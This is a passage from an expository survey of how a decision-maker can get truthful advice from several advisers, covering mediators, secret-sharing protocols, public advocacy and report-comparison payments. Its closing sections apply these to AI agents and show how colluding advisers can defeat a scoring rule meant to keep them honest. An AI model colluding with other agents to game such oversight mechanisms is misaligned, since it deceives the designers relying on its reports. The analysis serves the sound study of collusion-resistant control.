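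The rule fails if the two advisers collude. They can agree to always report 0, which guarantees acceptance and raises each adviser's average payoff from 1.48 to 3. They don't need to share their signals, and neither has a reason to break the agreement, because any other report would make acceptance less likely. No other rule would help, since the pair would send whichever reports made acceptance most likely. Only constant rules are 2-resilient here, so she gets 0.

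Best and colleagues' main results concern a large population of advisers among whom a fixed amount of evidence is divided, so each adviser holds less of it as their number grows. Let ω be the value of a proposal to the decision-maker, and suppose that the proposal is worth ω + 1 to every adviser. As the number of advisers grows, the distribution of ω approaches a normal distribution, which we can take to have mean 0 and variance 1. The decision-maker and the advisers disagree about the proposal when ω is between −1 and 0.

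In the limit, her best rule is to accept only if the reported ω lies in an interval. It rejects the worst proposals and also the very best ones, which everyone would like to accept. A slight exaggeration then has two effects. It can push a proposal just below the lower limit into the interval, or push one just below the upper limit out of it. Each adviser is willing to be honest if these effects cancel:

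φ(L)(L + 1) = φ(U)(U + 1),

where L and U are the limits and φ is the normal density. Choosing the best such pair for the decision-maker gives L ≈ −0.51 and U ≈ 1.96. If everyone is honest, she rejects an excellent proposal only about 2.5 percent of the time, and in return she can reject the proposals between −1 and −0.51, which make up about 15 percent of the total.

This example separates the two ways a coalition can gain. First, all the advisers could agree to send reports that average 0, whatever they have seen. Second, they could pool their signals to learn ω, then send reports that lead to acceptance exactly when ω is above −1.

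| What the advisers do | Each adviser's average payoff | Decision-maker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Coordinate without sharing evidence | 1.00 | 0 |
| Share evidence and coordinate | 1.08 | 0.24 |

Most of the advisers' gain comes from sharing evidence. The decision-maker is also better off than when they only coordinate, because advisers who share evidence reject proposals that are bad for everyone. She gets 0.24, the same as she would get from a single adviser who knew ω and chose the action himself. With full information she would get 0.40.

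These figures apply when the whole population colludes. Best and colleagues check only deviations by one adviser, so their result does not show how much a smaller coalition could gain. They also consider populations with different biases and find that the mediator should give more weight to the less biased group.

Their result also depends on dividing a fixed amount of evidence among the advisers. If each new adviser instead brought additional evidence, the state would rarely fall in the narrow range where the advisers and the decision-maker disagree, and she could get close to her full-information payoff.

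The mediator is important here too. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl study direct cheap talk, without a mediator, in which each adviser holds a distinct but interdependent piece of the information. This communication is completely uninformative with a single decision-maker but can be fully informative with several.

### Many noisy opinions on the same question

*Communication with Multiple Senders* (Chen, 2025) shows that when all advisers see noisy evidence about the same state, their errors may not average out as the panel grows, even if the advisers share one another's interests and mostly agree with the decision-maker. An example is a company's shareholders holding an advisory vote on an acquisition, with the manager making the decision. Each shareholder sees a favourable or unfavourable signal and votes yes or no. The manager sees the number of yes votes and cannot commit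 to a rule beforehand.

The acquisition can have a high, medium or low value, and everyone gets 0 if it doesn't go ahead. Chen uses the following payoffs for going ahead, where t is greater than 1.

| | High | Middling | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adviser | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Decision-maker | t | 1 | −1 |

The two sides disagree about middling acquisitions. Suppose the chance of a favourable signal is 0.6 in the high state, 0.4 in the middling state and 0.2 in the low state.

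If the middling state is impossible, earlier work that Chen reviews gives a critical value of t, which here is (0.6/0.2) × (0.8/0.4) = 6. When t is below 6, there are equilibria in which the advisers vote almost honestly and the decision-maker learns the state as the panel grows, but when t is above 6, the votes convey no information.

Adding even a tiny chance of the middling state changes this. An adviser's vote matters only if the other yes votes fall one short of the decision-maker's threshold. If everyone votes honestly, she wants to go ahead when about 40 or 60 percent vote yes but not when about 20 percent do, so she sets her threshold between 20 and 40 percent. In a large panel, a count near that threshold practically rules out the high state. An adviser can therefore assume that if his vote matters, the acquisition is middling or low, so he votes no even if his own signal is favourable.

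Chen proves that in a large panel each vote carries almost no information. Advisers always vote no when their signals are unfavourable, and nearly always vote no even when their signals are favourable. The expected number of yes votes stays below a fixed limit however many advisers there are, so the decision-maker never fully learns the state. If t is between 3 and 6, the votes convey no information once the panel is large enough. If t is below 3, they convey some, provided the middling state is rare enough. Chen derives these results for equilibria in which all advisers use the same strategy, but expects incomplete learning in other equilibria too.

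If advisers act alone, the decision-maker can solve the problem by committing to Chen's scheme, in which she secretly chooses between two thresholds. She almost always uses one between 20 and 40 percent, which leads to the decisions she wants, and occasionally uses one near 60 percent. When a vote matters at the higher threshold, the state is probably high, so the adviser wants to go ahead. The right mixture of thresholds makes advisers willing to report their signals truthfully. Because a vote is far more likely to matter at the higher threshold, the decision-maker rarely needs to use it, and her payoff approaches the full-information level as the panel grows. A mediator could run the same scheme without commitment from her, because she would want to follow recommendations that are almost always right.

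Chen considers only advisers who deviate alone. A large coalition can defeat the scheme by pooling its evidence. Suppose the usual threshold is 30 percent and more than a quarter of a large panel colludes. An adviser cannot tell from one favourable signal whether the state is high or middling, but a coalition can tell from hundreds of signals. Its members can then report honestly in the high state and all report unfavourable signals in the middling state. In the middling state, this brings the share of favourable reports below 30 percent, so the mediator recommends against an acquisition that every adviser dislikes. Lowering the threshold towards 20 percent would raise the share of advisers needed for this lie to almost half.

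### Small errors and a wide range of choices

The results so far concern a choice between two actions. When the decision-maker instead chooses a number, such as a budget, a false report can lead to a choice so far from what an adviser wants that it prefers to be honest. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, use this deterrent to get close to full revelation with only two advisers, if the range of possible states is large compared with the advisers' biases.

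The first version of their result needs no mediator. Each adviser usually sees the exact state but occasionally sees an unrelated random value. The decision-maker divides the range of possible states into equal blocks, divides each block into the same number of small cells, and asks the two advisers for different parts of a code that identifies the cell containing the state.

For example, suppose the state is in one of 100 cells, divided into 10 blocks of 10. Adviser 1 reports the cell's position within its block. Adviser 2 adds the block number minus 1 to that position, subtracts 10 if the total is above 10, and reports the result. If the state is in the fourth cell of the third block, adviser 1 reports 4 and adviser 2 reports 6. Neither number is much use alone, but together they identify the cell.

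If adviser 1 reports 3 instead, the decision-maker concludes that the state is in the third cell of the fourth block, nine cells too high. If he reports 5, her conclusion is nine cells too low. A false report by adviser 2 moves her choice by at least a whole block. When the range is wide enough, the cells can be small while the blocks remain large compared with the advisers' biases, so neither adviser wants to cause such an error. Every pair of numbers corresponds to some cell, so the decision-maker can interpret any pair of reports.

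An honest misreading also sends the mediator to the wrong cell, often a distant one, so misreadings must be rare. The code also breaks down if the advisers' signals vary continuously around the true state. Near the edge of a cell, each adviser is unsure which cell the other will report and may change his own report to avoid a mismatch. The other adviser then has a reason to adjust too, and successive adjustments can make the code stop working.

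Ambrus and Lu show that a mediator can get both advisers to reveal their signals fully for a broad class of such errors, even large ones, if the range of states is unbounded. Each adviser reports his signal. If the two reports are too far apart to have come from the same state, the mediator replaces them with random ones, drawn from a distribution with such heavy tails that each adviser's expected loss is infinite. Any false report has some chance of triggering this, so no possible gain makes lying worthwhile. This punishment isn't available for a yes-or-no decision, where the worst outcome for an adviser is the action he doesn't want.

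Both constructions protect only against an adviser who lies alone. Two colluding advisers can agree on the cell they want the decision-maker to choose and send the two numbers that identify it. With the mediator, they can often raise both signals by the same amount, which keeps the reports compatible and avoids punishment. If both advisers want a somewhat higher budget than the decision-maker does, either lie benefits both.

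Other work finds that equilibria that stop short of full revelation are more robust. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* requires an equilibrium to hold under a broad class of beliefs about the errors in the advisers' observations. Full revelation is then impossible, even as the range of states grows. *Monotonic Cheap Talk* (Lu, 2018) considers equilibria in which higher states never lead to lower reports, and higher reports always lead to higher actions. These equilibria also fall short of full revelation, but they can be made collusion-proof when the advisers can be ranked by bias. Apart from Arieli and colleagues' theorems, this is the only one of these results on noisy or divided evidence that directly addresses collusion.

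### Experts who run their own tests

Advisers may also choose what evidence to collect. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021), two experts with identical interests each choose a test. Their choices are public, but each expert sees his result in private and then sends a report. If both choose the same test, they see the same result, so conflicting reports show that at least one expert lied.

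Atakan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists in which both experts run the test that a single expert would choose if he could commit to reporting the result, and both report it truthfully. In the earlier product example, every good product and one in three bad products pass this test.

Two sellers can use this test without commitment. Both run it, and the customer buys only if both report a pass. If the product fails and one seller falsely reports a pass, the reports conflict and the customer doesn't buy. The sellers make a sale two times out of three, as often as a seller with commitment would.

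The harder part of the proof is finding the right response to conflicting reports. The customer doesn't know which seller lied, so her response must deter a lie whatever the true result was, and she must be willing to carry it out. In this example, refusing to buy is enough. Atakan and colleagues prove that a suitable response always exists for the experts' favourite test, but one may not exist for other tests. In one of their examples, experts who ran a fully informative test would not report its result honestly. Their result also holds when a second expert's interests lie between those of the first expert and the decision-maker.

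In the favourite-test equilibrium the customer gains nothing on average, as with a seller who can commit. In another equilibrium, she ignores reports based on anything other than a fully informative test, so the two sellers can do no better than to run that test and report honestly. They then sell half the time and she gets 0.5. Atakan and colleagues show more generally that, for almost all prior beliefs, if the experts can benefit from persuasion and none of the decision-maker's actions is redundant, there is also an equilibrium in which she gains.

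All of this relies on each expert expecting the other to tell the truth. If the sellers agree to report a pass after every test, their reports always match. Once the customer expects this, she stops buying, so the sellers go from two sales in three to none.

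## Consulting advisers without a trusted mediator

A decision-maker often has to hear her advisers directly, because she knows nobody who is both neutral and able to keep the reports secret. Some of the earlier rules still work without a mediator. When honest reviewers form a majority, the grant director can collect the five reports herself, work out the state and take the action she prefers. She needs a mediator when seeing the full reports would tempt her to break the rule, for example when all five reviewers name DB and the rule is to approve unless the state is B.

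Even then, a coarser question may be enough. Suppose she asks each reviewer only whether the state is B, and rejects if at least four say yes. If all five say no, she approves, since such a grant is good for her on average. A strict reviewer could volunteer that the state is DB, but he would say the same in DG, so she has no reason to believe him. She gets the same 0.5 as with a mediator, whatever the size of the coalition.

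This works because the rule never requires the reviewers to distinguish DG from DB. For other rules, she needs a substitute for the mediator. She can choose who speaks first and who hears the first speaker, or the participants can carry out the mediator's calculation among themselves.

### Speaking in turn

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who must choose a number, such as a budget. She consults two fully informed advisers in turn, and the second hears the first's report. Neither adviser faces a direct penalty for lying.

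A single adviser in this setting holds back a lot. Suppose the decision maker's ideal budget is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the adviser always wants 1/12 more than she does, and each of them loses the squared distance between the actual budget and their own ideal. In the most informative equilibrium, he tells her only whether her ideal is below or above 1/3, and she chooses 1/6 or 2/3. The cutoff is 1/3 because he then wants 5/12, which is midway between the two budgets, so he is indifferent between them. Her average squared error is 1/36, compared with 1/12 without advice.

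Krishna and Morgan show that when both advisers want a higher budget, the decision-maker does at least as well by consulting only the better of the two. If one wants a higher budget and the other a lower one, consulting both is always better. If each adviser reports only once, she cannot learn the state in every case, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can make this possible if the advisers' biases are not too large.

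Speaking publicly in turn lets advisers who share a bias coordinate without the pact they would need if they reported in private. In the earlier example, the two sellers reported in private, and neither could sell a bad product alone. If they speak in public, the first can call a bad product good, knowing that the second will agree.

### Making the second adviser prove its case

Opposed advisers can do much better if lying is burdensome to them. Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, studies fully informed advisers for whom bigger lies are more burdensome, as in the model of Sanesi and Vaccari. For example, they might have to spend staff time fabricating data, or face a penalty. The decision-maker accepts or rejects a proposal and wants to make the right decision without her advisers wasting resources on lies.

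For example, suppose a proposal is worth θ to the decision maker if she accepts it and 0 if she rejects it, where θ can be any number. A promoter gains 2 if she accepts, and an opponent gains 3 if she rejects. Each reports a value for θ, and a false report reduces that adviser's payoff by the difference between the reported value and the true one.

Private consultation fails here for reasons that depend on the advisers' biases. Two promoters who report separately would be honest if each acted alone, because the decision maker can reject the proposal whenever their reports differ. But if θ = −1, both can report 0, which makes the proposal look just good enough to accept. Each loses 1 by lying and gains 2 from acceptance. If either backs out, the reports differ and she rejects the proposal, so the pact is self-enforcing.

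If she instead consults one promoter and one opponent in private, one of them will sometimes lie, even without a pact. Suppose the promoter reports 0.5 and the opponent reports −0.5. If she then accepts, the promoter will lie when θ = −0.5, and if she rejects, the opponent will lie when θ = 0.5. The penalty for either lie is only 1. With more advisers on each side, honest equilibria can exist, but the advisers on one side can then lie together. Vaccari proves that no private arrangement is both efficient and coalition-proof.

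Consulting only promoters in public also fails, for the same reason as with the two sellers. The arrangement that works is *public advocacy*, Vaccari's term for consulting opposed advisers in public, one after the other. In the example, the promoter speaks first and the decision-maker responds as follows.

- If the promoter reports a negative value, she rejects, whatever the opponent says.
- If the promoter reports 0 or more, she accepts unless the opponent reports −3 or less.

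The first report thus determines what the second adviser has to prove. The threshold is −3 because the opponent would lose 3 by sending that report about a proposal worth 0, which is as much as he would gain from the lie. If the proposal is worth more than 0, he would lose more than he could gain, so a report of −3 or less convinces her that the proposal is bad. A report of −2 would not, because he could still gain by sending it about a good proposal.

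The table shows what happens when the promoter reports a value of 0 or more.

| True value θ | Opponent's cost of reporting −3 | Opponent's gain from rejection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Accept |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | Reject |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | Reject |

If the promoter lies about a bad proposal, the opponent always finds it worthwhile to stop the proposal, so lying would leave the promoter worse off. The promoter therefore tells the truth, and the opponent has no need to exaggerate. In equilibrium, both report θ exactly, the decision-maker always makes the right decision, and neither adviser incurs a loss from lying.

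This works only if the opponent hears the promoter's report before giving his own. If they reported at the same time and θ were −0.5, the opponent would have to report −3 in case the promoter was lying, and would lose 2.5 even when the promoter was honest.

The two advisers cannot gain by colluding, because they want opposite decisions whenever one of them disagrees with the decision maker. Vaccari shows that the equilibrium is strong in Aumann's sense, so it resists binding pacts as well as self-enforcing ones. Neither adviser would gain if they agreed, before learning θ, to get some bad proposals accepted and equally many good ones rejected, because in Vaccari's model no adviser's relative preference for acceptance falls as θ rises.

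Bribes, however, can defeat any good proposal worth less than 1 in this example, so the arrangement is not strongly 2-resilient. Suppose θ = 0.2 and the opponent pays the promoter 2.5 to report a value just below 0. The promoter gives up 2 and pays about 0.2 for the lie, so he gains about 0.3 overall, and the opponent keeps 0.5 of his gain.

The decision-maker also needs to know roughly how much the opponent has at stake. If she thinks it is 2, she will set the bar at −2, and he can get good proposals worth less than 1 rejected. If she thinks it is 4, meeting the bar won't be worthwhile for him on bad proposals with θ above −1, so the promoter can get them accepted. An error of one unit in her estimate therefore leads to wrong decisions on proposals within one unit of zero.

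On the grant panel, public advocacy could give the director more than any cheap-talk rule that must withstand the same coalitions. She could consult one lenient reviewer and then one strict reviewer. If the lenient reviewer recommends approval, the strict one can stop the grant only with an emphatic rejection. Making that report must carry a loss for him that is larger than his gain from stopping the grant in DG but smaller than his gain from stopping it in DB. She would then get her full 0.75 even if the two colluded without exchanging money, whereas cheap talk gives her at most 0.5 once three reviewers can collude. Vaccari shows that three possible reports (accept, reject and an emphatic reject) can be enough for this kind of equilibrium.

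### When lying is free

Lying must carry some penalty, though it can be small. If the penalty in the proposal example were only a tenth of the lie's distance from the truth, the bar would move from −3 to −30. If reports couldn't go below −10, the arrangement would stop working once the penalty fell below 0.3 per unit of distance. With no penalty, no report is extreme enough, because the opponent can send it about any proposal.

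She then learns nothing useful from the reports, because the promoter and the opponent want opposite decisions whatever θ is. Even a mediator could learn nothing from two such advisers, and having them speak in public does not change that.

Advisers with opposing interests can still be informative under cheap talk when the decision-maker chooses from a range of actions. Lu's monotonic equilibria, in which higher reports always lead to higher actions, can also be made safe against collusion if the decision-maker responds appropriately to unexpected reports.

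In the budget example, suppose one adviser wants a budget 1/12 above the decision-maker's ideal and the other wants one 1/12 below it. They report at the same time. The high-biased adviser reports 0 if the decision-maker's ideal budget is below 2/9 and 1 otherwise. The low-biased adviser follows the same rule with a cutoff of 7/9. The decision-maker adds the two numbers.

| Sum of the reports | Her ideal budget, if both are honest | Budget she chooses |
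|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 2/9 | 1/9 |
| 1 | From 2/9 to 7/9 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Above 7/9 | 8/9 |

Her average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.028 when she consults only one of these advisers. Each adviser is most useful when the truth goes against his bias. The one who wants a higher budget tells her when the ideal budget is very low, and the other tells her when it is very high.

If both advisers are honest, the high-biased one never reports 0 while the low-biased one reports 1. The decision maker's response to this pair of reports determines whether the advisers can collude. If she chose 0.6, neither adviser could gain by lying alone, but they could sometimes gain by lying together. For example, if her ideal were 0.7, the advisers would want about 0.78 and 0.62. Both would prefer 0.6 to the 0.5 that honest reports would bring, so they would send this pair together.

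If she adds the numbers, the unexpected pair also sums to 1 and leads to a budget of 1/2. No joint lie can then benefit both advisers, because whenever one would gain from a higher sum, he is already sending his highest number, and whenever he would gain from a lower sum, he is already sending his lowest. A budget of 1/2 is also her best choice if she thinks she has misheard one adviser and either mistake is equally likely, since the ideal budget is then as likely to be very low as very high. Lu proves that this method works for any number of advisers who can be ranked by bias.

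Monotonic equilibria are safe against collusion but, unlike the code of Ambrus and Lu, they cannot get close to full revelation when the range of states is wide. The middle intervals grow with the range, so the decision maker's losses increase without limit. Adding advisers does not help much. With uniformly distributed states and squared losses, Lu finds that the decision maker's best monotonic equilibrium uses at most two advisers, the least biased in each direction.

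### Computing the recommendation together

The participants can also carry out the mediator's rule themselves by exchanging private messages, if they have a way to calculate with the reports without revealing them to anyone.

The six-state example shows why secrecy matters. With three advisers who act alone, a mediator could give each of them 91/120, using a rule that recommends action 0 in state 3 and, with probability 0.45, in state 6. The decision-maker would not follow this rule if the advisers told her the state directly.

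*Secret sharing* solves the problem by splitting a number into pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing about it until someone combines enough of them. To keep any one person from learning the secret, its owner can encode it in a straight line. Suppose an adviser wants to share the number 6 among four people.

1. He picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 6 + 3x.
2. He gives person 1 the value at x = 1, person 2 the value at x = 2, and so on. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11, so the shares are 9, 1, 4 and 7.
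3. Any two people can combine their shares to find the line, and its value at x = 0 is the secret.

A person with one share learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is exactly one slope that fits the share. To protect against coalitions of k people, the owner uses a random curve of degree k instead of a line, so that any k + 1 people can recover the secret by combining their shares, while a group of k still learns nothing about it.

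People can also calculate with shares. If another adviser shares the number 2 as 7, 1, 6 and 0, each person can add the two shares they hold. The totals, again as remainders, are 5, 2, 10 and 7, which are shares of 8. Multiplication takes some extra messages, but people can combine additions and multiplications to build any rule the mediator could follow.

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* describes a protocol with four phases. Applied to the three advisers and the decision-maker, it works like this.

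1. Each adviser splits his report of the state into four shares and gives one to each participant, including the decision-maker. All four participants also pick a random number from 1 to 20 and share it in the same way.
2. Using only the shares, they work out which state most advisers named and add up the random numbers. If the state is 6, the result is action 0 when the total leaves a remainder below 9 after division by 20, which has probability 0.45. Everyone now holds one share of the recommendation, and nobody knows what it is.
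3. The advisers send the decision-maker their shares of the recommendation.
4. She checks that at least three shares fit together, reads off the recommendation and follows it.

She learns the recommendation but not the state or the random draw, just as she would with a mediator. As long as one participant picks a number at random, the others cannot bias the draw.

### How many players are needed

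The decision-maker's check in the last phase explains why the number of participants matters. Suppose four people hold the shares 9, 1, 4 and 7, and the third falsely reports 5. The other three shares still lie on one line, and no other three do, so everyone can see which share is false. With only the first three people, the shares would be 9, 1 and 5. The three pairs would then give the secrets 6, 0 and 4, so everyone would know that somebody lied but not who.

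Abraham and colleagues give the general thresholds. Their counts include every player, so the table's second column subtracts one for the decision-maker to give the number of advisers.

| Players needed in total | Advisers needed for coalitions of 1, 2 or 3 | What else the players need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3k | 3, 6 or 9 | Nothing beyond private channels | Exact, within a fixed number of rounds |
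| More than 2k | 2, 4 or 6 | A punishment, and knowledge of one another's payoffs | Exact, but with no fixed limit on the number of rounds |
| More than 2k | 2, 4 or 6 | A broadcast channel | Approximate |
| More than k | 1, 2 or 3 | Cryptography | Approximate, and may take long |

Abraham and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds. For example, with 3k players or fewer, some games have a mediated equilibrium that the players cannot reproduce without a punishment or one of the other aids. With 2k or fewer, a punishment and a broadcast channel are not always enough even for an approximate version, and the players need cryptography. Each bound shows that there is some game for which no protocol works, but a particular decision may still be easy, like the grant decision that the director can settle with a coarser question.

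A punishment is an action that the players take when they detect a lie but can't identify the liar. It must leave every possible liar worse off than honesty would, whatever he knows. With only two actions, this is often impossible. If honest reports lead the grant director to approve in DG, a strict reviewer already gets the decision he dislikes, so she has nothing worse to threaten him with. A third action that hurts everyone, such as cancelling the funding round, could serve as a punishment if the reviewers believed she would carry it out.

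A protocol that relies on punishments also cannot have a fixed deadline. If it always ended by a certain round, a player could at some point learn everything he needed and stop cooperating without fearing punishment. The number of rounds must therefore be random, although the expected number can be small. Abraham and colleagues point out that an earlier three-player protocol by Elchanan Ben-Porath had a fixed length and so could not work in general.

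In the approximate versions, a coalition can gain at most a small amount ε by deviating. With more than 2k players and a broadcast channel, which sends everyone the same message, the players can make ε as small as they like without lengthening the protocol. With fewer players, they have to rely on cryptography and assume that nobody has the computing power to break it. The protocol's expected length then depends on the payoffs, and without a punishment it also grows as ε shrinks.

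Faulty players and slow networks raise these thresholds. If up to t players may behave arbitrarily in addition to the k who collude, the first threshold becomes 3(k + t). To withstand one colluder and one faulty player, the decision-maker would need six advisers instead of three. If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, nobody can tell a silent player from a slow one. For this case, *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* puts the threshold at more than 4k players.

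These results also require the mediated equilibrium to resist coalitions that include the decision-maker. The full-information majority rule meets this requirement because the director already gets the decision she wants in every state. The rule of approving unless the state is B fails it, because in DB a strict reviewer and the director would both gain by pooling what they know and rejecting the grant. The general theorem therefore does not cover that rule for coalitions of two or more, even though the coarser question implements it.

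*The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) applies the thresholds to advisers who act alone. Three advisers and a decision-maker make four players, which is enough to reproduce anything a mediator could achieve. With only two advisers, the players also need a punishment to do this. The paper concludes that, with two advisers, a mediator cannot make all three players better off than every unmediated conversation would. If it could, the players could threaten to fall back on a conversation that is worse for all of them, and this threat would let them reproduce the mediator's result themselves. However, this argument compares average payoffs, and the threat cannot deter an adviser who knows that honesty will bring him the worst outcome in the current state.

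With one adviser and two possible actions, a mediator cannot raise the best payoff that either the adviser or the decision-maker could get from talking directly. With three actions, a mediator can help both. In Arieli and colleagues' example, there are three equally likely states and three actions, both numbered 0, 1 and 2. The adviser gets 1 if the action matches the state, and the decision-maker gets 1 if the action is the next number up (with 0 following 2). A mediator who tosses a coin to choose between these two actions gives each of them an average payoff of 1/2. Both get less in direct conversation, however long, because the adviser can follow what the decision-maker has learned so far and steer her beliefs. With a mediator, he doesn't know which of the two actions she has been advised to take.

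Joint computation still requires the players to trust that nobody can intercept their private messages, and some versions also need a trusted system for issuing cryptographic keys. Abraham and colleagues argue that joint computation may suit groups that form online for a single purpose, because they may not have time to find a mediator they all trust.

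## Paying advisers by comparing their reports

Under every rule so far, the mediator can influence an adviser only through the decision. If a seller lies, the most the mediator can do is recommend against the sale. This doesn't help against a lone seller who wants a sale whatever the quality, or against two advisers who want opposite things. Payments give the mediator another way to influence advisers, because they can depend on an adviser's report as well as the decision-maker's action. For an AI adviser, the payment could be a reward in training, which would use few of the designer's resources.

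### When someone can check the facts later

Payments work best when the truth eventually becomes known. In Geffner's model of binding promises between one adviser and a decision-maker, a seller can offer a guarantee. Suppose the seller in the product example earns 1 from any sale and promises to pay the customer 2 if the product turns out to be bad. He would then lose 1 overall by selling a bad product, so he recommends only good ones. The customer follows his advice and gets 0.5 on average instead of 0, and the seller never has to pay.

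The seller can also design the promise for his own benefit. He announces a lottery in which he promises nothing with probability 1/3, and with probability 2/3 promises to destroy 2 units of his own money if he sells a bad product. Only he sees the draw. He then recommends every good product and one in three bad products, so he sells as often as the earlier seller who could commit to a disclosure policy. Geffner proves that this match holds in general when the adviser can promise only to destroy money and can choose among promises by a private lottery.

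The outcome also depends on who makes promises first. If the decision-maker promises first, there is always an equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff, but there may also be equilibria worse than any in the original game. If the adviser promises first, the total never falls below what the best fixed action would give, but the highest total may not be achievable.

Paying advisers based on the verified state deters joint lies as well as individual ones, because agreeing on a story doesn't change the facts. Collusion becomes a problem when nobody can verify the state and the mediator has to judge each report by comparing it with the others.

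### Paying for agreement

In the earlier example, the reports of the seller and his rival are worthless to the customer under cheap talk. The seller gains 3 if a bad product is sold, and the rival gains 3 if a good one is not. Suppose the mediator pays each of them 4 if their reports match and nothing if they differ, and recommends a purchase only if both say "good". The rival could still block the sale of a good product by calling it bad, but he would gain 3 and lose 4. The seller cannot get a bad product sold alone and would lose 4 by trying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the customer gets her full 0.5.

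The payment does not deter joint lies, because matching false reports earn the same 4 as matching true ones. Two sellers would still call every product good. The payment therefore removes the limits caused by lone liars but not those caused by coalitions.

When the evidence is noisy, the payment itself can give advisers a reason to collude. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) uses the example of clients who review a plumber. The plumber is good with probability 0.8 and bad otherwise. A good plumber satisfies 90 percent of clients, and a bad one satisfies 15 percent. A satisfied client therefore expects another client to be satisfied with probability 0.87, and a dissatisfied client expects this with probability 0.39.

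The review site compares each review with one other review. It pays $1.54 if both are positive, $2.62 if both are negative, and nothing if they differ. If the other client is honest, a client expects to earn $1 more by being honest too. A satisfied client expects $1.34 from a positive review and $0.34 from a negative one, while a dissatisfied client expects $1.60 from a negative review and $0.60 from a positive one.

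An honest client earns about $1.40 on average. If all the clients agree to write positive reviews whatever happens, each earns $1.54, and if they agree on negative ones, each earns $2.62. Honest clients earn less because the plumber's work varies, so their reviews sometimes disagree. Both pacts are self-enforcing, because a client who writes a different review matches no one and earns nothing.

### A score that deters every lone liar

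The payments for the plumber's clients were chosen for one problem. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) give a general method for choosing payments in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They study AI agents that act as well as send reports, and whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. An adviser's *type* is everything private about it: what it wants, what it can do, what it knows and what it believes about the others. The designer asks each adviser for its type and can set rewards as high as she likes.

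Let b_r(s) be the probability that an adviser of type r gives to the others being of types s. An adviser that reports r when the others report s receives the *quadratic score*

S(r, s) = 2b_r(s) − Σ b_r(z)²,

where the sum runs over everything the others might report. If the adviser's true type is t and the others are honest, its expected score is

Σ b_t(z)² − Σ [b_t(z) − b_r(z)]².

The first sum doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero if the adviser tells the truth. A lie therefore lowers the expected score by the squared distance between the adviser's real beliefs and the beliefs it pretends to have.

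The full reward is Λ S(r, s) − u_r(ω, a), where Λ is a positive number and u_r(ω, a) is the payoff an adviser of the reported type would get from action a in state ω. Subtracting this payoff leaves an honest adviser with no stake in the decision. Any action the designer did not ask for brings an infinite penalty.

Bergemann and colleagues show in Proposition 7 that a large enough Λ makes honesty and obedience an equilibrium for *any* rule the advisers can carry out, provided there are at least two advisers and no two types of the same adviser hold the same beliefs about the others. In the proof, a false report makes the designer subtract the wrong payoff, which can benefit the liar by at most M. It also lowers the liar's expected score by at least Λδ, where δ is the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of two types. An adviser therefore gains nothing by lying if Λ is at least M/δ.

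This gives the designer much more freedom than cheap talk, which imposes inequalities on x(ω). But she has to know what each type would believe about the others. If two types have nearly the same beliefs, δ is very small and Λ has to be very large. If the advisers' preferences depend on the state, she must also eventually learn the state to subtract the right payoff. Bergemann and colleagues describe the result as a benchmark.

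Their example has two advisers and two equally likely states, 0 and 1. In state 1 both advisers see the signal H. In state 0 one of them, chosen at random, sees L and the other sees H. Each adviser takes action 0 or 1, and the designer gets 1 if both actions match the state and 0 otherwise. The advisers always prefer action 1, so if left alone they would both take it, and her expected payoff would be 1/2. She asks for their signals and instructs both to take action 1 if both report H and action 0 otherwise.

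An adviser that sees L knows that the other saw H. An adviser that sees H believes there is a 2/3 probability that the other also saw H. Putting these beliefs into the formula gives the following scores.

| Own report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the other adviser is honest. An adviser that sees H expects (2/3)(7/9) + (1/3)(1/9) = 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. An adviser that sees L expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Lying lowers the expected amount by 2/9 in both cases, so honesty is an equilibrium for any positive Λ, and the designer gets 1.

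### A pact that pays more than honesty

An adviser sees H three quarters of the time, so an honest adviser earns (3/4)(5/9) + (1/4)(1) = 2/3 on average, in units of Λ. If both advisers instead agree to always report H, each earns 7/9. The designer then tells them to take action 1 every time and gets 1/2, the same as if she had left them alone.

Increasing Λ makes this worse. The penalty for lying alone grows with Λ, but so does the gain from the pact, which is Λ/9 for each adviser.

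This pact shows that honest reporting is not 2-resilient against binding pacts that the advisers make before they see their signals. The pact has to be binding. If one adviser always reports H, the other can earn 1 instead of 7/9 by switching to L, which leaves its partner with 1/9. The pact would fail if the advisers tried to agree after seeing their signals, because an adviser that has seen L already expects the highest possible score and would refuse. A side payment could persuade it, since when one adviser has seen H and the other L, two reports of H earn them 14/9 in total, compared with 10/9 for honest reports.

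A coordinator can make a similar pact self-enforcing. It chooses a pair of reports at random and tells each adviser only which report to make. It picks H for both with probability 5/7, and each of the two mixed pairs with probability 1/7. For an adviser told to report H, the probability that the other was also told H is 5/6, so it expects 2/3 from either report and has no reason to disobey. An adviser told to report L knows the other was told H, and it earns 1 by obeying if the other obeys too.

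| What the advisers do | Average score of each | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both always report H | 7/9 | 1/2 |
| One always reports L, the other H | 1 and 1/9 | 1/2 |
| Follow the private coordinator | 5/7 | 1/2 |

Moreno and Wooders let every coalition use a coordinator of this kind, so a designer who relies on colluders betraying one another should first check whether the colluders could find one.

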